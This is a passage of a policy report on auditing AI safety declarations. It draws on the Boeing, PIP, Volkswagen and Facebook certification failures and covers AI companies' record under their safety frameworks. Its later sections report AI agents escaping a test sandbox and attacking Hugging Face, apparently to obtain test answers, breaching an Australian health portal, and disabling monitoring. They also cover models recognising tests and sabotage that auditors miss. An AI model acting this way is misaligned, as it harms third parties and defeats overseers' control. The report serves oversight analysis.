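Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest compensated airlines. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. A judge rejected a proposed guilty plea that December.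 In 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge in return for $1.1 billion in payments and reforms, and in 2026 an appeals court let the dismissal stand.

The independence problem also persisted. In September 2025, almost ten years after the settlement that was supposed to correct it, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included interfering with safety officials' independence, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

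Taking certification work back from Boeing only partly helped. HSToday reports that when the FAA reapproved the MAX in 2020, it decided for itself whether the design changes met its rules. But Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions during that review.

### PIP breast implants

In Europe, breast implant makers needed a certificate from a "notified body", a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. PIP declared that its implants met European standards, and TÜV audited PIP's quality system, the procedures it used to make and check the implants.

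PIP was using low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical silicone, as Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) explains. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but announced its visits, so staff could hide the industrial silicone. PIP's founder later admitted that he had told them to deceive the auditors. TÜV didn't test the implants or examine the company's business records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that the delivery notes and invoices alone would have shown that PIP wasn't using approved silicone. TÜV replied that it was also a victim of the fraud.

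The fraud came to light because surgeons reported that an unusual number of PIP implants were rupturing. In 2010, French inspectors found that the company was using industrial silicone, and in 2013 a French court sentenced its founder to four years in prison for fraud.

PIP was insolvent by then, so patients sought compensation from its certifier, TÜV. Schmitt claimed €40,000 after having her implants removed, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). The German court hearing her case asked the EU's highest court what the law required of certifiers.

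In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. It had to act only if it had evidence that a device might break the rules. This gave certifiers an incentive to look less closely, because they would then be less likely to find evidence that would oblige them to act.

The court also held that certifiers exist to protect patients, but it left national courts to decide whether patients could sue them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). Germany's federal court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

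A regulation the EU adopted in 2017 now requires notified bodies to visit makers of such devices without warning at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. A maker still chooses and pays its notified body.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

American carmakers certify the crash safety of their own vehicles, but they need an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a model. For the certificate, they run standard laboratory tests and submit the results, and the agency repeats the tests on some vehicles.

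Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests. In these tests, a car follows a fixed schedule of speeds on rollers, so its wheels turn while the steering wheel stays almost still. Volkswagen's software detected such signs and switched the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Owners had no practical way to notice the excess emissions.

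Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software was in cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The company used it to deceive regulators for about six years, even though they could test the actual cars.

The discovery came from a test that the software didn't recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted cars with measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the 2014 results prompted regulators to investigate.

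Volkswagen first blamed its diesel cars' high emissions on technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. They and the EPA then refused to certify the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests.

The requirement for prior approval had not revealed the cheating, but it later helped regulators get a confession. Without the power to withhold approval, a regulator would have had to rely on fines and lawsuits, and the company could have kept selling new diesels while it contested them.

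Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, on top of the much larger cost of compensating owners and buying back cars. The case suggests that heavy penalties don't deter companies that expect to pass every check. After Volkswagen's test-cheating software was discovered, the EPA told carmakers that it was adding tests to look for similar software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. It didn't say what the tests would be. Unpredictable tests may matter for AI too, because some models can recognise when they are being tested.

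### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about privacy. The binding order banned the company from misrepresenting how much user information other companies could get, or what it did to verify their privacy protections, according to *FOIA Cases* by EPIC, an American privacy group. It also required an outside assessment of Facebook's privacy programme every two years.

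Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, which gave favourable opinions for periods ending in 2013, 2015 and 2017. The last opinion, *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), examines "Management's Assertion" that the company had a comprehensive privacy programme, using "Company-specific criteria". Facebook therefore wrote both the declaration and much of the standard for judging it. In an earlier assessment, PwC said it had used inquiry, observation and inspection to test whether Facebook's privacy controls worked.

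A researcher created a quiz app that collected information about the people who installed it and their Facebook friends. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The collection affected up to 87 million people. It took place from 2014 to 2016, according to EPIC, so it fell within the periods of PwC's second and third assessments.

Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper article in December 2015. It asked the researcher and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, but it didn't inform the FTC or most of the users affected. PwC later completed its third favourable assessment of Facebook. Months after that, in March 2018, a former Cambridge Analytica employee spoke to journalists, and the public learned how large the transfer was.

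PwC assessed whether Facebook's privacy programme met criteria that Facebook had helped to set, and its opinion may have been correct by those criteria. But they may not have covered the main danger. At the time, Facebook's systems allowed many apps to collect information about users' friends, so the data could leave even if Facebook's controls worked as designed.

The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had used deceptive disclosures and settings and done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue. The new order required the assessor to collect and test its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers said. It also gave the FTC the power to approve and remove the assessor, although Facebook still paid the assessor. Speaking about such oversight, former FTC commissioner Kovacic told the Daily Herald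 that "we've been trying to do it on the cheap".

Illinois's audits of AI developers could have the same gap as PwC's assessments, because auditors will check developers against safety frameworks that the developers write themselves.

### Three possible causes

The table compares how each check worked and how the truth came out.

| Case | Who checked | What they checked | How the fault came to light |
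|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA, partly through Boeing employees | Boeing's descriptions and safety assessments, and the plane itself in test flights | Two crashes |
| PIP implants | A certifier that PIP hired | The quality system, during announced visits | Ruptured implants, then an official inspection |
| Volkswagen diesels | Volkswagen and the EPA | Real cars in a standard laboratory test | Measurements on the road by university researchers |
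| Facebook | An accounting firm that Facebook hired | Managers' claims about privacy controls | A former Cambridge Analytica employee and journalists |

Three weaknesses recur in these cases, though none explains all four failures: the checker depended on the company, the company could predict the check, and the checker looked at paperwork instead of the product.

Some assessors depended on the firms they assessed. Boeing employed its authorised representatives, PIP paid TÜV, and Facebook paid PwC. But Volkswagen's cars also passed tests in government laboratories, whose staff had no reason to please the company. The cases also don't prove that TÜV or PwC went easy on their clients, since both might have missed the faults even if someone else had paid them. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence on whether auditors are more lenient when the firms they audit pay them.

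The predictability of checks was decisive for Volkswagen and probably for PIP, which had time to hide its materials. It mattered less at Facebook, which knew when each assessment was due, but there is no evidence that it hid anything especially for the assessors. Boeing couldn't hide the plane, but its staff could predict that the term "new function" would attract attention, so they chose a different description.

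TÜV and PwC mostly examined systems and records. The FAA had access to the plane but relied on Boeing's documents to understand MCAS. Volkswagen is again the exception to this reliance on documents, because officials measured exhaust from real cars. But testing a product isn't enough if it can behave differently during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

Fixing one weakness could therefore leave another. An independent AI auditor might repeat the EPA's mistake if it ran the same published test on every model. Even with surprise visits and full access to documents, it might repeat PwC's mistake if it checked only whether the company had followed its own rules.

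In all four cases, though, the company largely controlled the evidence the checker relied on. Boeing chose how to describe MCAS, and PIP decided what its auditors would find in the factory. Volkswagen controlled how the cars behaved in the laboratory, and Facebook wrote the claims that PwC examined. The truth came out through evidence the companies didn't control, such as wreckage and measurements on the road.

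This is discouraging for the declaration about biological weapons, because weak safeguards might produce no such evidence until somebody used a weapon. The most useful precedents are the road measurements and the former employee. Outside researchers can test a released model in ways its developer didn't expect, and staff can report a skipped test. Neither outside testing nor staff reporting was part of the official check in these cases, so a government would need to protect and perhaps pay for both.

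### What four failures can't show

These cases show that official approval or an outside audit doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't show that attestation would have worked better. Boeing would have faced even less scrutiny without the FAA, and part of the FAA's mistake was turning some of its own approval into something close to attestation.

These cases also can't be used to calculate how often certified products fail, because they were chosen for having failed. Congress spent 18 months investigating the Boeing 737 MAX because of its crashes, and safe airliners don't get that scrutiny. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General notes that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record. The FAA delegated certification work to manufacturers for much of that time, so delegation was in place for many safe aircraft as well as for the MAX.

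The same problem makes it hard to learn causes from failures alone. Suppose that client-paid certifiers approve 900 products and independent ones approve 100, and that 1 per cent of each group turn out to be dangerous. Client-paid certifiers would have approved nine of the ten dangerous products, even though who paid made no difference. To find out whether who pays matters, researchers also need to know how many products in each group turned out to be safe.

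The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure received about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others, and it already knew which system had failed. Without that knowledge, an auditor in 2016 would have had to pick out the 10-second simulator test from thousands of other results. Engineers on successful projects also raise concerns that colleagues dismiss, but those emails usually stay private. To learn whether such warnings are a good sign of danger, investigators would have to search the records of safe planes as thoroughly as they searched those of the MAX.

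## The record of AI developers under their own declarations

AI developers have made public safety promises since at least 2023, and some have been legally binding in California since January 2026. Researchers have scored what the companies publish, campaigners have compared the companies' model releases with their safety frameworks, and regulators have begun to demand documents.

Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. An allegation is a claim by someone other than the company, which the company may dispute, while an admission comes from the company itself and a finding comes from a court, regulator or official auditor that has examined the evidence. By early December 2026, frontier developers had made several admissions and faced many allegations, but no court or regulator had publicly found that any of them had broken a frontier AI law.

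### Scoring companies against their promises

In 2023, fifteen companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for answers. Two researchers separately scored each company, and the whole team then settled their disagreements.

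The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it describes.)

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise, but it may still have done so. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail.

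The scores can also be too generous. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. Meta earned a point on child protection for working with child safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The promises were also vague. The two scorers at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, almost a quarter. An auditor with full access to a company's files would find it just as hard to decide whether the company had met a commitment to "empower" its safety teams. Wang and colleagues recommended precise commitments and a public report from each company on how it had met them. The White House Accord of September 2026 does not require such a report.

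Another scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that cover training data, computing power, risk tests and the effects of models once people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies that disclose little. All the companies submitted reports in 2024, but some didn't in 2025, and the researchers gathered the information on six companies themselves. However, Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, and neither was one of those six.

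Companies usually publish the results of their risk tests but often leave out the details that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a model was trained on the answers.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) goes further and grades safety itself. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). In the institute's summary, the best grade for a safety framework is a B-.

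These grades are expert opinions, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers agreed. One reviewer runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation and has publicly criticised OpenAI's compliance. But the experts had to rely mostly on what companies chose to publish, which is a more serious limitation than any bias.

OpenAI came first in the White House study and had the best record on risk assessment in the 2026 index, which used evidence up to 3 June 2026. In June and July, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) got into an Australian government health portal and attacked the company Hugging Face. Neither scorecard gave any sign that OpenAI's test environments were so weak.

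### New York City's audits of hiring software

Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028, but New York City has required them for a simpler kind of AI since 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to applicants. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

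The other employers may not have broken the law. An employer largely decides for itself whether its software counts as an automated decision tool, so outsiders can't tell whether one that publishes nothing has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. The study's title refers to this problem.

The city's enforcers had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

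The city had particular trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). These were the most important violations to find. The city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

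This is an official finding, but mainly about the regulator. The 17 cases were potential violations that nobody had proved.

Frontier developers should find it harder to avoid an audit in this way, because the laws define them by computing power and revenue, and there are few of them. But the New York rules had another weakness that Illinois may repeat. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they left auditors to decide how to access the software, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and both publish a valid audit.

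### The first dispute under SB 53

California's SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. For such models, the framework calls for safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

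The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, which SB 53 forbids, by releasing the model without those safeguards. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests and that internal experts agreed. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive way to measure autonomy, but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

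Critics said the wording was clear. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher points out that OpenAI wrote near the start of its report on the model that it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29, the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

The two sides disagreed mainly about the meaning of a rule that OpenAI had written, and hardly at all about what OpenAI had done. OpenAI published its interpretation in the same report that announced the release. Under SB 53's good-faith exemption, a vague framework gives a company a better defence than a precise one. The law would also have let OpenAI change the rule openly before the release.

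The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Ten months later, it has apparently not announced a decision on the allegation.

The question returned in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Several experts thought that at least one of the models had reached "critical", the highest risk level in OpenAI's framework (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*). A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI says in the framework that it will then stop further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

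OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this, but said it was reviewing the incident and would publish a report. The Midas Project's founder thought a plain reading put the models in the critical category, but conceded that the definition was open to dispute because it also mentions previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". He also noted that the models had worked on their own for days. That makes it much harder for OpenAI to say the models lacked long-range autonomy, although it doesn't prove that the less capable February model had it.

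### Companies that reinterpret or rewrite their rules

Gallagher describes similar disputes at other companies. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

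In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The mode's score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6 per cent, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a new risk evaluation after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later that Google had also run additional ones. The Midas Project suspects that the mode already ran on a new model, which Google announced a week later.

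These are a campaign group's allegations, and the xAI case took place before SB 53 came into force. But like OpenAI, each company replied that its rule didn't apply to the model in question.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety standards. According to Gallagher, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to satisfy the law. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause from the original policy. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened such promises.

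Changing a voluntary policy isn't a breach. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, defended changing it by saying the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of that pressure.

His explanation fits the deterrence condition. The gain from a false declaration, g, is much larger if the truth would force a company to stop developing its best model. A weaker framework therefore makes it easier for a company to tell the truth, but a true declaration is then less useful to the public. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with its legal framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow.

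### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

The most serious known incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing experimental models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents attacked the company over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

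OpenAI admitted the attack, called it a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and better monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In August the company also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it didn't follow its own internal policies.

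The complaint comes very close to alleging false safety declarations, but its title cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. This may be because the older laws aren't limited to SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. California doesn't seem to have brought a case based mainly on SB 53.

The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They would exceed a $20 million gain only if the court counted more than 4,000 violations per defendant. An order to change its testing or hand over profits could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the penalties.

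OpenAI's spokesperson said California's lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

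Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could produce evidence. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said the suit might lead to a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, and 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, according to Myrow. Florida's Attorney General asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, Tom's Hardware reports. California and Delaware secured 20 promises from OpenAI when they allowed it to restructure as a public benefit corporation. One requires its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according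 to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

Four advocacy groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in one lawsuit. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at more than one developer, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled vote counts in Georgia. These are also allegations in court, although the complaint relies on press reports for many of them.

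### Questions from Brussels

The European Commission has begun using its powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models but hasn't yet accused anyone of a breach. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

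The AI Office also questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A misleading answer to a formal request can itself lead to a fine, unlike a misleading blog post.

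Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because the incidents happened during internal tests and the act has exemptions for research. If the exemptions apply, a developer's most dangerous experiments could fall outside the rules that govern its finished products.

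### What OpenAI reported, and when

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that held health statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

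OpenAI may have taken some of that time to notice the breach. The California complaint says that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks only after the one on Hugging Face. But a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't push the company to look for incidents sooner. SB 53's 15-day deadline probably wouldn't have applied, because the breach injured nobody. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to tell California's emergency office, not necessarily Australia.

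OpenAI has also published accounts of its own incidents. It had described 19 by 16 October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). For example, agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI also reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

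These reports are valuable because outsiders could hardly have discovered some of the incidents, especially those inside the company. They are also incomplete. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had published only 27 of those incidents. Many of the incidents may have been minor, and OpenAI told Myrow that it had found no other as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

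The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times.

A true statement can also leave out what matters. OpenAI said that the July attack hadn't affected customer data. Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five of its customers' datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement could easily have concluded that no company's customer data was affected.

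The lawsuit may make other developers less willing to report. OpenAI's admissions are now part of the case against it, while a company that never searched its logs would have had nothing to admit. Under the theory of self-reporting, a company that confesses should get a smaller penalty, but neither SB 53 nor the Unfair Competition Law guarantees this. A court could still take OpenAI's cooperation into account.

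### Staff and outside evaluators

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

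Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

No court or regulator has decided which account is right. OpenAI could have had legitimate reasons, because a developer must protect secrets such as its security details. But other employees can't see the evidence either, and some may now hesitate to tell an outsider about a skipped test. In the earlier example of 20 employees, cutting each one's chance of reporting a breach from 2 to 0.5 per cent would cut the chance of any report from one in three to about one in ten.

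SB 53 protects employees who go to the Attorney General, but it may not protect those who talk to a private evaluator, even though the evaluator may understand the problem much better than a state lawyer.

OpenAI gave METR deep access to examine how the company monitors its own AI agents. METR found gaps, which OpenAI has since acted on, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). OpenAI agreed to the examination voluntarily, and a developer with more to hide could refuse one.

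### How many breaches a paper audit would have caught

In a paper audit, the auditor reads a company's framework, test records, incident lists and public statements but doesn't test its models or security. The table lists nine known or alleged breaches from 2025 and 2026. The last column gives a judgement of what a paper audit would probably have found with full access to the documents.

| Breach | Status | Would a paper audit have caught it? |
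|---|---|---|
| xAI released a model that exceeded its own limit on lying | Allegation; xAI said the limit didn't apply | Yes, by comparing the score with the limit |
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards | Allegation; OpenAI said its framework didn't require them | Yes, but the auditor would have had to interpret the wording |
| Google relied on old risk tests for an updated Deep Think | Allegation; Google said it had run additional tests | Yes, by checking which version Google tested and when |
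| OpenAI published only 27 of more than 80 incidents | The state says OpenAI admitted the total; whether the public was misled is an allegation | Yes, by comparing the internal and public lists |
| OpenAI didn't treat its models as "critical" | Allegation; OpenAI didn't answer directly | Possibly, if records showed how the company had classified them |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Admission | Probably not |
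| An OpenAI agent got into the Australian health portal | Admission | Probably not |
| OpenAI's agents disabled monitoring | Admission | Probably not |
| Anthropic's model got into three organisations' systems | Admission | Probably not |

A paper audit would therefore probably have caught four of the nine, all concerning what a company did or said, and possibly a fifth. It would probably have missed the other four, which concern what a company's models did. For example, an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI had the isolated test environment it described and a policy for using it. But the models escaped through a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about, so the flaw wouldn't have been in the documents.

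The auditor might have done better with activity logs. California alleges that there were signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, which a thorough auditor might have noticed. But logs from large AI experiments are enormous, and OpenAI's own staff apparently missed the signs or didn't act on them.

Even four out of nine may overstate what a paper audit would add. The Midas Project found the xAI, OpenAI and Google cases by reading public documents and asking questions. An official auditor could still have settled whether those companies had broken their rules, which a campaign group can't do. Only finding the gap between 80 incidents and 27 required private information.

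None of the nine involves biological weapons. Perhaps those safeguards worked, or perhaps nobody outside the companies could have seen them fail.

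## Technical tests of whether an auditor can check a safety claim

A competent, honest auditor who is independent of the developer avoids the problems with fees and favours that spoiled the reports in Gujarat, but may still be unable to tell a true safety declaration from a false one. Whether the auditor can do so depends on what the developer claims and what the auditor can examine.

| Claim | Example | Could a good auditor tell today whether it is true? |
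|---|---|---|
| The company followed a procedure | "We ran the required tests on the version we released" | Usually, if the question is whether a test took place; often not, if it is whether staff ran the test properly |
| The model has an ability | "The model can find unknown flaws in software" | Yes, because one genuine demonstration is enough |
| The model lacks an ability | "The model can't help a novice make a pathogen" | Only as far as the auditor has tried to draw the ability out |
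| The safeguards hold | "Nobody can get that help from the model" | An auditor can prove this false but can't prove it true |
| The model has no hidden aim | "The model doesn't secretly work against its users" | Only if the aim would be easy to notice |

### Claims that a company followed a procedure

Test logs can usually show whether a test took place. But a team can run every required test badly, for instance by using too few examples or a weak method, and the log will still look complete.

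*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often auditors notice sabotaged research. An expert researcher carried out 10 new AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions meant to reach a wrong conclusion. In one, the researcher found no effect because they ignored a technique that would have made it appear.

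Twenty-five auditors then carried out 104 audits. They had the final report, the code, and logs of file changes and commands. They could use AI assistants and rerun experiments with unlimited computing power, but could spend only 90 minutes of their own time on each audit. They knew each project had a 50 per cent chance of being sabotaged.

In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the auditor of the sabotaged project would have been more suspicious 59 per cent of the time (an AUROC of 0.59). Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. The auditors fully identified a planted flaw in only 17 per cent of the cases where they could have, and together they completely missed 16 of the 33 flaws.

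Auditors could find one flaw and still miss others. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified a serious flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none noticed the other two serious flaws.

An audit of a developer would last much longer than 90 minutes, which might help the auditors. Their score rose from 0.51 after half an hour to 0.59 at the end, although this improvement could be due to chance. The saboteur also had an advantage, because they already knew the honest result and only had to work out how to change it. A developer that reran a test because it disliked the result would have the same advantage.

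An auditor's suspicion is also a poor basis for a penalty. At a threshold that caught 51 per cent of the sabotaged projects, auditors would have accused 31 per cent of the honest ones. If only one project in 100 were sabotaged, more than 98 per cent of the accusations at a similar threshold would be false.

AI auditors may already be better than people at finding flaws. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.73 and fully identified 32 per cent of the flaws without running any experiments, but the sample was too small to be sure that it beat the human auditors. People and AI systems found different flaws, so an audit could use both.

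### Abilities that a model has and abilities that it lacks

An auditor can show that a model has an ability by finding one way to get it to succeed. Showing that the model lacks the ability is harder, because that claim is true only if no method works, and an auditor can't try every possible prompt, tool and kind of extra training.

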